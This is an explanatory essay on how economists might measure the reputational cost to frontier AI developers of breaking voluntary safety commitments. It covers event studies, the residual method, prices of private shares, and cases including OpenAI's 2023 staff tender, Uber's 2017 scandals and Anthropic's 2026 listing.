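# Measuring reputational cost to privately held frontier AI developers

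## What reputational cost is and why share prices often cannot measure it

Reputational cost is the value a company loses because customers, staff, investors or partners trust it less. It excludes fines, damages owed to people the company has harmed, and the cost of repairing whatever went wrong. If a car maker sells a model with bad brakes, for example, the regulator's fine, the settlement with injured drivers and the cost of the recall are not reputational costs. The reputational cost is the profit the company loses in later years because distrustful buyers stay away, plus the extra that lenders, suppliers and engineers charge because they trust it less.

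Economists have estimated such losses since the early 1980s, usually from share prices. This method is hard to apply to the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has no public share price, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has had one only since November 2026. Both have made public commitments about safety. If either company breaks such a commitment or becomes involved in a scandal, outsiders need other evidence to tell whether it lost anything.

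### Reputation as security for a promise

A borrower who pledges a house gives the lender a reason to expect repayment, because the borrower would lose the house by defaulting. When a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, and no law requires it to, it usually backs the promise only with its reputation. That reputation works as security only if it is worth money and breaking the promise would reduce its value.

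The condition fits on one line. Let G be what the developer gains by breaking the promise (a launch three months sooner, say), p the chance that outsiders find out, F the fines and damages that follow if they do, and L the reputational cost. A developer that cares only about money keeps the promise when

G < p × (F + L)

For a voluntary commitment, F may be close to zero, in which case the expected cost of breaking the commitment depends almost entirely on p × L. If p is one half and L is $2 billion, that cost is about $1 billion, so a developer would gain financially by breaking the commitment for a launch worth $3 billion, but not for one worth less than $1 billion.

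People outside the company also have to be able to observe L, at least roughly. A legislator choosing between a voluntary commitment and a statute needs some idea of whether the developer would lose anything by breaking the commitment, and so does a business customer who relies on it. A developer can see its own cancellations after a scandal, but a loss that its rivals cannot see does little to discipline them.

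### The residual method

Company accounts do not record reputation, so economists estimate its loss indirectly. They take the fall in a company's market value when misconduct comes to light, subtract the parts explained by legal penalties and other direct costs, and attribute the remainder to lost reputation. Karpoff and Lott (1993) used this method in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* to study companies that had committed fraud. According to a University of Washington article on the research, the average fall in share value was $60.8 million, and fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of it. They attributed the remaining $57 million or so to lost future sales and higher costs.

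In the best-known application, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin collected all 585 enforcement actions that US federal authorities began between 1978 and 2002 against companies for misstating their accounts. For each company, they found the days on which news of the case came out. Share prices fell by an average of 25% relative to the market on the day of the first public sign of trouble, such as an admission of irregularities or the departure of an auditor. They fell by 14% on news of an investigation and by about 7% on each later announcement by the authorities. Karpoff and his colleagues added up each company's losses over all these days and converted them into dollars.

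They then had to deal with a complication that is peculiar to accounting fraud. A company that is worth $150 on honest books may trade at $165 because it has invented some assets. When the truth comes out the price should fall back by $15 even if nobody trusts the company any less. Karpoff and colleagues call this the readjustment effect, and estimate it from the assets that the companies later wrote off. Their formula is

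reputational loss = total fall in value − fines − class-action settlements − readjustment effect

For the 384 companies with both share-price and accounting data, the sums came out as follows.

| Component | Amount ($ billion) | Share of total fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total fall in market value | 152.5 | 100% |
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Class-action settlements | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Readjustment effect | 37.4 | 24.5% |
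| Reputational loss (the remainder) | 101.5 | 66.6% |

For each dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar on discovery and a further $3.08, of which $0.36 was legal penalties and $2.71 was lost reputation. Among companies that survived the process, the reputational loss was $3.83. These figures are calculated from the dollar totals. The often-quoted ratio, a reputational loss "over 7.5 times" the legal penalties, is slightly too high, but not by enough to matter, because the printed share for class actions is 5.53% while the dollar amounts give 5.63%. With the correct share, the ratio is just under 7.5.

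The other headline number, an average loss of 38% of market value, can overstate losses because it adds up percentage falls on successive dates. Two falls of 60% add up to 120%, although the real loss is 84%. The average is 51% for the wider group of 424 companies with any share-price data, which implies an average summed fall of roughly 174% for the 40 companies not in the smaller group. The dollar figures avoid this problem because Karpoff and colleagues multiplied each fall by the company's value on the day before.

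The remainder includes every error in the other terms. The calculation assumes that investors, on the day of the news, correctly guessed on average the fines and settlements that came years later. It also uses a wider idea of reputation than the definition above, since Karpoff and colleagues include the cost of new monitoring and of managers' time spent on the investigation. Those are closer to repair costs, and including them raises the estimate. Other choices lower it. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange during their cases, so later losses went unrecorded, and some of the write-offs behind the readjustment effect had nothing to do with fraud. These errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, but a remainder of two-thirds would still be substantial after a sizable correction.

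The study also gives a rough value for p, the chance of getting caught. The 585 cases equal about 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts over the same years. At that rate, the expected penalty for each dollar of inflation would be about $1.24, on top of giving back the dollar. Karpoff and colleagues call such detection rates very rough, because many restatements are innocent and many guilty companies never restate.

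Applying the method to a broken safety commitment means subtracting different losses. There may be no invented assets, but something like the readjustment effect can still occur. If a developer had been launching early by skipping tests, part of its value depended on a pace it cannot sustain, and losing that part is a correction. The prospect of stricter regulation after a scandal also lowers the company's value, even if trust in the company doesn't change. Unless an analyst estimates and subtracts both losses, they will be counted as reputational cost.

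There is also reason to expect L to be small for promises of this kind. Karpoff and colleagues argue that a damaged reputation costs a company money because customers, suppliers and investors change the terms on which they deal with it. They found larger losses at companies that depend more on implicit contracts, the unwritten understandings that a court would not enforce. People who never deal with the company cannot impose losses in this way. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, by Armour, Mayer and Polo, reports that earlier studies found small and insignificant losses where misconduct harmed the public at large. A commitment to hold back a dangerous model mostly protects people who are not the developer's customers. In some cases, then, the developer may well lose nothing by breaking it, and a useful measurement has to be precise enough to distinguish no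 loss from a loss that a cruder measurement would miss.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates the total fall in value, which is the first term of the subtraction. It estimates the effect of news from the part of a share's return that the market's movement does not explain. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard description of the method.

The analyst first chooses the event and the event window, the days over which to look for an effect. The window is often two days, the day of the news and the day after, because companies often make announcements after the exchange closes. The analyst then chooses an estimation window, a longer period before the event used to estimate how the share price normally moves. MacKinlay mentions 120 trading days as an example and uses 250 in his own illustration. The two windows should not overlap, or the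 event would distort the estimate of normal movement.

Over the estimation window the analyst fits the market model, a straight line relating the share's daily return R to the return Rm on a broad index such as the S&P 500:

R = α + β × Rm + ε

Here α is the share's average daily drift, β is how strongly it moves with the market, and ε is everything else that happens to it on a given day. The standard deviation of ε, written σ, measures the ordinary noise. The abnormal return on a day in the event window is the actual return minus the return expected from the market's movement that day:

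AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

Adding the abnormal returns over the n days of the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return, CAR. If the event had no effect, CAR should be around zero, with a standard deviation of about σ × √n. The test statistic is therefore

z = CAR / (σ × √n)

and by the usual convention a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant at the 5% level. When there is no effect, chance alone produces a value that large about one time in twenty.

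A hypothetical developer has a market value of $200 billion. One morning a newspaper reports that the company released a model without the safety tests it had promised. Over the 120 days before the story, the company's α was zero, its β was 1.5 and its σ was 2%.

| | Share return | Market return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the report | −6.0% | −1.0% | −1.5% | −4.5% |
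| Next day | −1.5% | +0.4% | +0.6% | −2.1% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −6.6%. Its standard deviation is 2% × √2, or 2.8%, so z is −2.3 and the fall is statistically significant. The loss in dollars is 4.5% of $200 billion plus 2.1% of the $188 billion left after the first day, or about $12.9 billion. If investors expect $1 billion in fines, $2 billion in damages and $0.9 billion in repairs, the remaining $9 billion is the reputational cost.

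Noise makes this estimate much less clear than it looks. The 95% confidence interval around −6.6% runs from about −12.1% to −1.1%, which is a loss of between $2 billion and $24 billion. Subtracting the $3.9 billion of direct costs leaves a reputational cost between −$2 billion and $20 billion. It is fairly certain that the company's value fell, but not that it fell by more than the direct costs, even with a large two-day drop and perfect daily data.

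MacKinlay warns that tests on a single event "are not likely to be useful", and his own example shows why. He took 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index. For the 238 that brought bad news, the average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was −0.68%, with a standard error of 0.10%, so the effect was unmistakable. But averaging over 238 announcements reduces the noise by a factor of about fifteen. For any one of them, the noise was about 1.5%, more than twice the effect. Karpoff and colleagues also averaged over hundreds of companies, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of companies and scandals, and no two of the scandals are much alike.

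### Where the method fails for a private company

The procedure requires a share that trades continuously. A private company has no daily returns from which to estimate α, β and σ. Its shares do change hands from time to time, but those prices are a poor substitute for daily ones because noise grows with the length of the window. With a σ of 2% a day, the noise is 2.8% over a two-day window and about 16% over the 63 or so trading days of a quarter, so an abnormal fall over a quarter would have to exceed 31% to pass the test. Kothari and Warner's *Econometrics of Event Studies* similarly concludes from the wider literature that short-window methods are quite reliable but long-window methods still have serious limitations.

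The event must also be a surprise and have a clear date. Prices move when investors learn something, so if rumours of a broken commitment circulate for weeks before a newspaper confirms it, most of the fall has already happened by the day of the story. The press covers the large AI developers closely, and a leaked memo or a resignation letter has a date whether or not the company is listed. But a private company has no duty to disclose lawsuits, provisions for fines or lost contracts in regular public filings, so the news is patchier and the analyst lacks the figures to subtract. The fraud cases also unfolded slowly, over more than 50 months on average, and Karpoff and colleagues could measure the losses only by counting the days of dated announcements and ignoring the months in between.

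Other news can also distort the estimate. An event study attributes the whole abnormal return to the event, so it works only if nothing else important happened to the company in the same days. Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024) examined tests that compare how different companies' shares respond to one event, and found that other events on the same dates regularly produce false findings. In some cases, nearly half of the tests were significant at a level where only 1% should have been by chance. They recommend comparing the event-day result with results from the same test on ordinary days before the event. For AI developers, the other news is usually a new model. If a company launches one in the week of a scandal, investors and users have two reasons to change their minds about the company.

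With enough events, an analyst can discard the contaminated ones. *ESG Reputation Risk Matters* (Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues, 2023) looked for sudden bursts of criticism on Twitter about the environmental, social or governance records of companies in the S&P 100, an index of 100 large US companies. It dropped every burst that fell within five days of an earnings release or a news report about a controversy, which left criticism with no obvious fine or lawsuit attached. Share prices fell by an average of 0.29% on the day of the 665 remaining bursts. This method selects events without direct costs instead of subtracting those costs afterwards, though criticism that no news report prompted is probably milder than a real scandal. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 0.29% fall is more than $4 billion, but with a σ of 2% it would be undetectable on any single day.

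### Which developers have a share price

As of early December 2026, some frontier developers are publicly traded and others are privately held. Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta have traded publicly for many years. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) put SpaceX's expected valuation that week at $1.8 trillion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in what Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described as the biggest public stock offering ever.

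OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a US listing on 8 June 2026 but warned that the listing might "be a while", because some of what it wanted to do would be easier as a private company (The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026), then in September ruled out a listing that year, citing concerns about the safety of AI (Taipei Times, *OpenAI will not go public this year*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the latest listing date and reports that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had sought $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion in September but, according to the same report, cut both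 targets because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Some of that reduction could be reputational, but it could equally reflect stronger rivals or weaker demand for AI shares in general, and two valuations a few months apart are not enough to tell which.

Among smaller developers, Mistral AI in France, DeepSeek in China and the American start-ups Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab were all built with private funding. Measuring reputational cost to any of them that stays private poses the same difficulty as it does for OpenAI, with less outside data to compensate.

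A listing does not solve the problem at once. By 4 December Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days, and a 120-day estimation window will not be available until about the middle of May 2027. SpaceX has only about 120 trading days so far. For a newly listed share, an analyst can use a cruder version of the market model that sets α to zero and β to one, so that the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. Karpoff and colleagues used this version throughout. MacKinlay advises it only where necessary, because a share that usually moves twice as far as the market will show a negative abnormal return whenever the market falls, which could be mistaken for the effect of a scandal. A new listing also provides no share price for earlier events, such as the public dispute with the Pentagon that Anthropic fell into in February 2026. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, one share price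 covers the AI laboratory together with advertising or rockets, which dilutes the effect of any reputational damage to the laboratory.

Each substitute reflects the trust of a particular group. Investors' trust shows in the prices of private share sales and of shares in listed companies that own part of a developer. Consumers' trust shows in app downloads, daily use, subscriptions and ratings, and businesses' trust shows in their spending and their use of a developer's models through its programming interface (API). Staff who distrust a developer can resign, turn down its job offers or ask for more pay.

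## Prices paid for private shares

Investors trade private companies' shares even though no exchange lists them. If a scandal makes investors trust a developer less, they should offer less for its shares, and the fall in price would be a first estimate of the developer's loss. Whether a published price reflects that fall depends on who sets it, how often they revise it and what rights come with the share.

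### Where the prices come from

| Price | Who sets it | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding round, in which the company sells new shares | The company and the lead investors | Every few months to every few years |
| Tender offer, an organised sale in which staff or early investors may sell at one set price | The company and the main buyers | Perhaps once or twice a year |
| Broker platform | Individual buyers and sellers, or the broker's own formula | Trades are irregular, but some brokers publish daily estimates |
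| Special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold a block of shares | The vehicle's organiser | Whenever an organiser finds shares to offer |
| Mutual fund's valuation of its own holding | The fund manager | Daily in principle, published about quarterly |
| Listed fund that holds private shares | Traders on a stock exchange | Continuously |
| Pre-listing derivative, a bet on the price at which the shares will trade | Traders, mostly on cryptocurrency exchanges | Continuously |

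Funding rounds get the most press. Journalists usually report a valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. A "post-money" valuation includes the cash the company has just raised, and a "pre-money" valuation excludes it. A company with a pre-money valuation of $90 billion that raises $10 billion has a post-money valuation of $100 billion, even though no one's estimate of what the business is worth has changed.

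The average price per share in a funding round can be misleading if some shares were sold at prices set earlier. The broker Forge's *Anthropic IPO* lists the terms of Anthropic's rounds. In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Most of that money was for shares priced at $589.01, but about $5.5 billion was for shares priced at $50.48 or $20.93. Those two lower prices also appear in rounds from 2024 and 2025, so these shares probably came from older agreements that converted at prices fixed back then. Dividing the total raised by the number of new shares gives about $246, which no investor agreed to pay in May.

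Except for the derivatives, all the other prices come, directly or through a fund, from the secondary market, where holders sell existing private shares and the company receives no money. A tender offer is the most orderly kind of secondary sale, but its price often depends on the last funding round. In February 2026, Anthropic was planning a staff sale at the same pre-money valuation it was discussing with investors for a funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Those two prices would not be separate pieces of evidence, because both would come from the same negotiation.

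Brokers match individual sellers with buyers. Forge also publishes a daily "Forge Price" for about 200 companies, derived from recent trades, investor activity and other market data. On a day without trades this price can only be an estimate, although it looks like a share price on a chart. Forge showed no price for Anthropic in the months before the listing. It will not handle a sale without the company's explicit approval, and Anthropic had warned that unapproved transfers would be void. Brokers may also have an interest in the prices they quote. The broker Augment says in a newsletter, *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record*, that it has not independently verified the secondary-market indications it reports, and that it or its affiliates hold a position in Anthropic.

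The buyer of an interest in a special-purpose vehicle owns part of the vehicle, not the shares inside it. The organiser usually charges a fee, so a buyer might pay $105 for $100 worth of shares. Legal doubt lowers the price. Anthropic's warning covered interests in its stock as well as the stock itself, and a buyer who saw a one-in-five chance of ending up with nothing would pay at most $80 for the same shares. A legal warning can thus cut the price of an interest in such a vehicle by a fifth even if nobody's trust in the developer has changed.

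Mutual funds must value their private holdings every day because their investors can buy and sell every day. Fund managers estimate the values themselves and publish them weeks after the date they refer to. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) found that managers changed their valuations only once every 2.5 quarters on average, that different managers valued the same company differently, and that large revisions came when the company next raised money.

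A listed fund has a market price, but its shares can trade far above or below the value of what it owns. In April 2024 Destiny Tech100, a New York-listed fund with holdings in SpaceX and OpenAI, briefly traded at around twenty times the value of its assets. A fund's other holdings also dilute any change in a developer's value. If a developer makes up 5% of a fund and loses a tenth of its value, the fund's assets fall by 0.5%, which is too little to detect among price swings of that size.

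The newest prices come from perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date whose holders gain or lose as the price moves. They let traders who own no shares bet on a company before it lists. The amounts are small for companies of this size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026) reported that two days before Anthropic's listing, open positions on the exchanges Binance and Hyperliquid came to about $422 million. The contracts then implied a company value of about $1.7 trillion, or about $4,000 for every dollar of open positions.

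### How a loss appears in stages

The price from a funding round stays the same until the next round, whatever happens in between. Fund managers' valuations tend to catch up gradually, because the managers look at the previous valuation and adjust it part of the way. A simple formula describes this. Let V be the true value of a company, V* the published value, and θ (theta) the fraction of the gap that managers close each quarter:

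V*(this quarter) = V*(last quarter) + θ × [V(this quarter) − V*(last quarter)]

Suppose a scandal cuts a company's true value from $100 billion to $90 billion at the start of a quarter, and θ is 0.4.

| Quarter | True value ($ billion) | Published value ($ billion) | Published change ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the scandal | 100 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 90 | 96.0 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 93.6 | −2.4 |
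| 3 | 90 | 92.2 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 90 | 91.3 | −0.9 |

An analyst who looked only at the first quarter would report a 4% loss, while another who saw only the third-quarter fall of 1.5% might attribute it to news from that autumn.

If θ is known, the analyst can reverse the smoothing:

V(this quarter) = V*(last quarter) + [V*(this quarter) − V*(last quarter)] / θ

For the first quarter, this correctly gives 100 − 4/0.4, or 90. But nobody publishes θ, and dividing by it magnifies errors. With a θ of 0.4, a $1 billion error in this quarter's published value becomes a $2.5 billion error in the estimate.

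Smoothing also distorts significance tests. Published values move less than true ones, and each quarter's change resembles the one before, but the usual event-study formula treats the changes as independent. With a θ of 0.4, an analyst who applied that formula to the sum of four quarters of published changes would understate the noise by about a third and too often mistake ordinary movement for the effect of a scandal.

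### Preferred and common shares

Investors in funding rounds usually buy preferred shares, while staff hold common shares or options on them. Preferred shares typically carry a liquidation preference. If the company is sold or closes down, this gives their holders the right to get the purchase price back before common shareholders receive anything.

Suppose a company sells new investors a 10% stake in preferred shares for $100 million, which gives it a post-money valuation of $1 billion. After a scandal, a rival buys the company for $600 million. The investors' 10% would be worth $60 million, so they use their liquidation preference to take back $100 million instead. The common shareholders divide the other $500 million, where the valuation had implied $900 million. The company has lost 40% of its value and the common shareholders have lost 44%, but the preferred shareholders have lost nothing,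 so the price of the preferred shares would understate the loss.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) measured how far such rights distort valuations. It modelled the value of each class of share in 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, using the share terms in legal filings. Reported valuations were on average 48% above estimated fair value, because the usual calculation values every share as highly as the newest preferred share. For common shares the excess was 56%. Some investors had much stronger protection than a right to their money back. In 15% of the companies the newest investors had a guaranteed return if the company listed, and in 30% they ranked ahead of all other investors. The payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 in 2014 and listed at $9 a year later. Under the 2014 contract, it had to give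 the earlier buyers extra shares to make up the difference.

After a scandal, a company can offer investors better terms instead of a lower price. An investor who thinks the shares are worth 15% less may still agree to the old price in return for a guarantee. The headline valuation then stays the same, and outsiders may never see the contract that reflects the loss.

The distortion was probably small for Anthropic. Forge reports that Anthropic's preferred shares carry an ordinary liquidation preference equal to their purchase price, and that all the recent rounds rank equally. Such a preference usually lapses when a company goes public, which by May 2026 was the most likely outcome for Anthropic.

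### When demand falls and the price does not

The price in a tender offer is fixed before anyone decides how much to buy or sell, so a fall in demand does not lower it as it would in an ordinary market. Demand can affect only the number of shares that change hands, and sometimes it does not affect that either.

Suppose buyers want $10 billion of a developer's shares at the tender price but staff offer only $6 billion, so each buyer gets 60% of what it asked for. If a scandal then cuts demand to $7 billion, staff still sell $6 billion of shares at the same price, and each buyer gets 86% of what it asked for. Only someone who had seen the order book could detect this 30% fall in demand. If demand fell to $4 billion instead, the price would still be the same, but $2 billion of shares would go unsold.

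Anthropic's own tender, completed in April 2026, had excess demand of this kind. TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that several investors got fewer shares than they sought because staff chose to sell less than the programme could have bought. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun in February, while the company was arranging the sale. The excess demand makes a collapse in investors' confidence very unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate fall, because nobody has published how many shares they would have sought without the dispute.

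The company also decides whether a sale happens, who may sell and how much, and it can postpone a tender if the timing looks bad. Prices are therefore most likely to be missing just after bad news, when an analyst most needs them, and an average over the sales that took place tends to understate the harm.

### The OpenAI staff tender of 2023–24

The best-known test of a private share price in a crisis happened at OpenAI. In October 2023, the press reported a planned sale of staff shares, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. (OpenAI staff then held rights to a share of future profits, which worked much like shares.) On 17 November the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman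 back under a mostly new board.

The sale went ahead. In mid-February, the New York Times report *OpenAI Completes Deal That Values the Company at $80 Billion* (Metz and Mickle, 2024) put the valuation at "$80 billion or more". Other outlets had reported $86 billion throughout. The difference probably reflects rounding by different sources, not a 7% price cut, but the company published no price that would confirm either explanation.

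If the price was unchanged, a very large lasting loss is unlikely. Thrive had weeks in which to ask for a discount or withdraw, and a buyer who believed that OpenAI was now worth $50 billion would hardly have paid $86 billion. For smaller losses the evidence is much weaker. Thrive was already a shareholder, so a lower price would have reduced the value of its existing stake. And the sale closed almost three months after Altman's return, when the main cause of any loss had gone. It cannot show what OpenAI would have been worth if the staff had left, or even what it was worth during the five days in between. (Microsoft, a part-owner, did have a share price on those days, which is a separate piece of evidence.)

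An unchanged price was also a poor result compared with the market. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, rose by about 17% between mid-October 2023 and mid-February 2024. Subtracting the market's return, as for a newly listed share, gives OpenAI an abnormal return of about −17%, or a loss of some $15 billion relative to the market. But if OpenAI's daily noise was 2%, as in the earlier examples, the noise over those 83 trading days was about 18%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 53% to a gain of 19%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the February price as a new valuation when the parties had settled on it in October.

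The sale also gave staff a financial reason to want the company intact, so whether the sale went ahead affected how many of them stayed. The tender therefore influenced the crisis as well as providing a measure of it.

### OpenAI's funding in 2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Soon afterwards, shareholders had trouble reselling their shares. Bloomberg reported in April that one broker could not find buyers for about $600 million of OpenAI shares, while investors were eager to buy shares in Anthropic. Demand for OpenAI shares recovered later in the year. A temporary drop in demand like this is hard to express as a percentage fall in price, because sellers who refuse to lower their price complete no sale, and the journalist has to rely on the broker's account of how hard they tried to sell.

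*OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's autumn round had brought in about $11 billion by 6 November, at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, from investors including SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Up to $9 billion more was to follow. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disputed on television that the company had first asked for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and said that figure had originated in a media report. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company was still having difficulty closing the round in early December.

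The $1.4 trillion figure was at most an asking price, which nobody paid, so the reduction to $1.25 trillion does not establish a loss of $150 billion, or 11%. Measured between prices that investors did pay, OpenAI's value rose by about 47% from March to November. This comparison assumes that the March figure was post-money, so that both valuations cover the same shares. There could still be a reputational cost if the value would otherwise have risen more. To find it, the analyst needs to estimate what the price would have been without the damage to trust, and an asking price is a weak basis for that estimate.

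Investors also had reasons to pay less that had nothing to do with trust. AI shares fell sharply that autumn. Ehsan noted that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had lost 21% in a month, and Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, connected the weak round with heavy selling of Google, Amazon and Intel. Anthropic is a useful comparison because it is in the same industry and was selling shares at the same time. Investors had talked of valuing it at about $2 trillion, but by early November some put it at $1.5 trillion, a drop of 25%. OpenAI's drop was 11%. The comparison is rough because both starting points are expectations, but on these figures investors did not penalize OpenAI more than its closest rival.

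Investors also had company-specific reasons. *OpenAI stöter på motstånd* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (金融界, 2026), a fuller account of the same Financial Times reporting, adds that some investors in both companies thought OpenAI should be worth at least 20% less than Anthropic. Anthropic's market value was then about $1.4 trillion, which would put OpenAI at no more than $1.12 trillion. Anthropic had also just raised more than $100 billion from investors, some of whom might otherwise have bought OpenAI shares.

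One complaint in that account does concern trust. Investors objected that OpenAI often described its business by its annualised revenue, which scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, and presented non-binding commitments as future spending. An adviser to wealthy clients said that, for the first time in the adviser's experience of AI fundraising, none of them was interested in the round. If investors discounted the shares because they doubted the company's figures, that discount is a reputational cost. But it would result from how OpenAI reports its finances, not from breaking a safety commitment, and nobody has separated it from the effect of OpenAI's losses.

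### Uber in 2017

The ride-hailing company Uber is the fullest precedent for a private technology company going through a long series of scandals, because it later went public and had to disclose some of what had happened. In late January 2017, taxi drivers in New York stopped work at John F. Kennedy airport to protest against President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Uber kept operating and turned off its surge pricing there. Many people saw this as an attempt to profit from the strike, and a campaign to delete the app spread as #DeleteUber. In February, a former engineer described sexual harassment at the company. Google's sister company Waymo then sued Uber over trade secrets, and reports followed that Uber had used software to avoid regulators. The chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned in June. In November, Uber admitted that it had hidden a data breach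 affecting 57 million people.

At the time, the New York Times reported that more than 200,000 people had deleted their accounts. In April 2019, Uber wrote in the prospectus for its listing that "hundreds of thousands of consumers stopped using the Uber platform within days". The company had about 40 million monthly riders worldwide in late 2016, so the immediate loss was probably one or two per cent of them. The prospectus did not give the number who came back. It also showed that the total value of bookings rose by 79% in 2017, from $19.2 billion to $34.4 billion. With growth that fast, an outsider looking only at annual totals would have seen no sign that the scandal had lost Uber customers.

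Fund managers had begun to lower their valuations by the middle of 2017. The Wall Street Journal reported that Vanguard and two other managers cut theirs by 15% for 30 June, from $48.77 a share to $41.46. T. Rowe Price cut its valuation by about 12%, and Fidelity made no change. Although they were valuing the same company on the same day, with access to much the same news, their estimates of the loss ranged from zero to 15%.

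A week after Uber admitted to the breach, a group led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank offered to buy existing shares at about $33 each, which valued the company at $48 billion. Shareholders accepted, and the deal closed in January 2018. The price was 32% below the $48.77 investors had paid in the previous round, in 2016. The residual method would start from the roughly $20 billion fall in total value.

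But SoftBank's group also bought $1.25 billion of new preferred shares from Uber in the same deal, at the old price of $48.77, so the estimated loss is 32% or zero depending on which price an analyst uses. The group paid an average of roughly $34.50 across all the shares it bought, worth about $9 billion in total, which is a discount of 29%. That average is closer to the shares' real value than $48.77, since the small purchase at the old price let Uber say that its valuation had not fallen. Factors other than reputation could still explain some of the discount. Early investors and staff had had few chances to sell for years and may have accepted a low price to get cash. SoftBank was buying in bulk and had threatened to invest in Uber's rival Lyft instead. Uber also lost about $4.5 billion that year.

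Later prices suggest that much of the discount was temporary. In the spring of 2018 other investors bought existing shares at $40, about 21% more than SoftBank's group had paid a few months earlier. Uber listed at $45 in May 2019. A new chief executive may have restored trust in those months, or the first sellers may have been unusually desperate, and the recovery would look the same either way. The comparison with 2016 also understates the discount, because the Nasdaq Composite rose by about 40% between the 2016 round and the end of 2017. A company that had only kept pace with the index would have been worth well over $48.77 a share.

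The most useful lesson for AI developers is probably that the evidence arrives slowly. The scandals began in January 2017. Fund managers first cut their valuations as of the end of June, a large transaction followed almost a year after the scandals began, and the company's own figures on lost users came after more than two years. By then, an analyst had to separate the effects of several scandals, a change of chief executive and two years of growth.

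### Anthropic's private prices against its offer price

Anthropic's listing gives a chance to check private prices against a public one. The rounds that Forge lists ran as follows.

| Date | Price per share | Post-money valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | $56.09 | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $140.97 | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $259.14 | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $589.01 | $965 billion |

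The price per share rose by 127% in the 105 days between the February and May 2026 funding rounds, a period that includes the worst of the Pentagon dispute. At that rate of growth, a 10% loss of value would set the price back about two weeks, which no one could detect from these two prices alone.

In November Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. This price is not directly comparable with the earlier $589.01, because the company had evidently split each old share into several new ones. It had about 1.6 billion shares when it was valued at $965 billion, and about 18 billion when it was valued at $1.5 trillion in November. The valuations are the better comparison. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the $1.5 trillion as a fully diluted figure, which counts shares the company has promised but not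 yet issued.

Some of the increase since May was new cash. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, which comes to $93.5 billion. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that partners including Google and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. The partners' shares carry no votes, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two classes' other rights as identical except on conversion, so preferred terms do not distort this price. If the $1.5 trillion includes all the new money, the business without that money was worth about $1.38 trillion, 43% more than the $965 billion at which investors had valued it in May.

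Most of the 43% gap could reflect new information rather than a mistake by the May investors. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of the year and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so the company took in more in the third quarter than in the first two combined. The private price may have been accurate in May but out of date by November, and an out-of-date price is as useless as a wrong one for measuring the effect of, say, a scandal in August.

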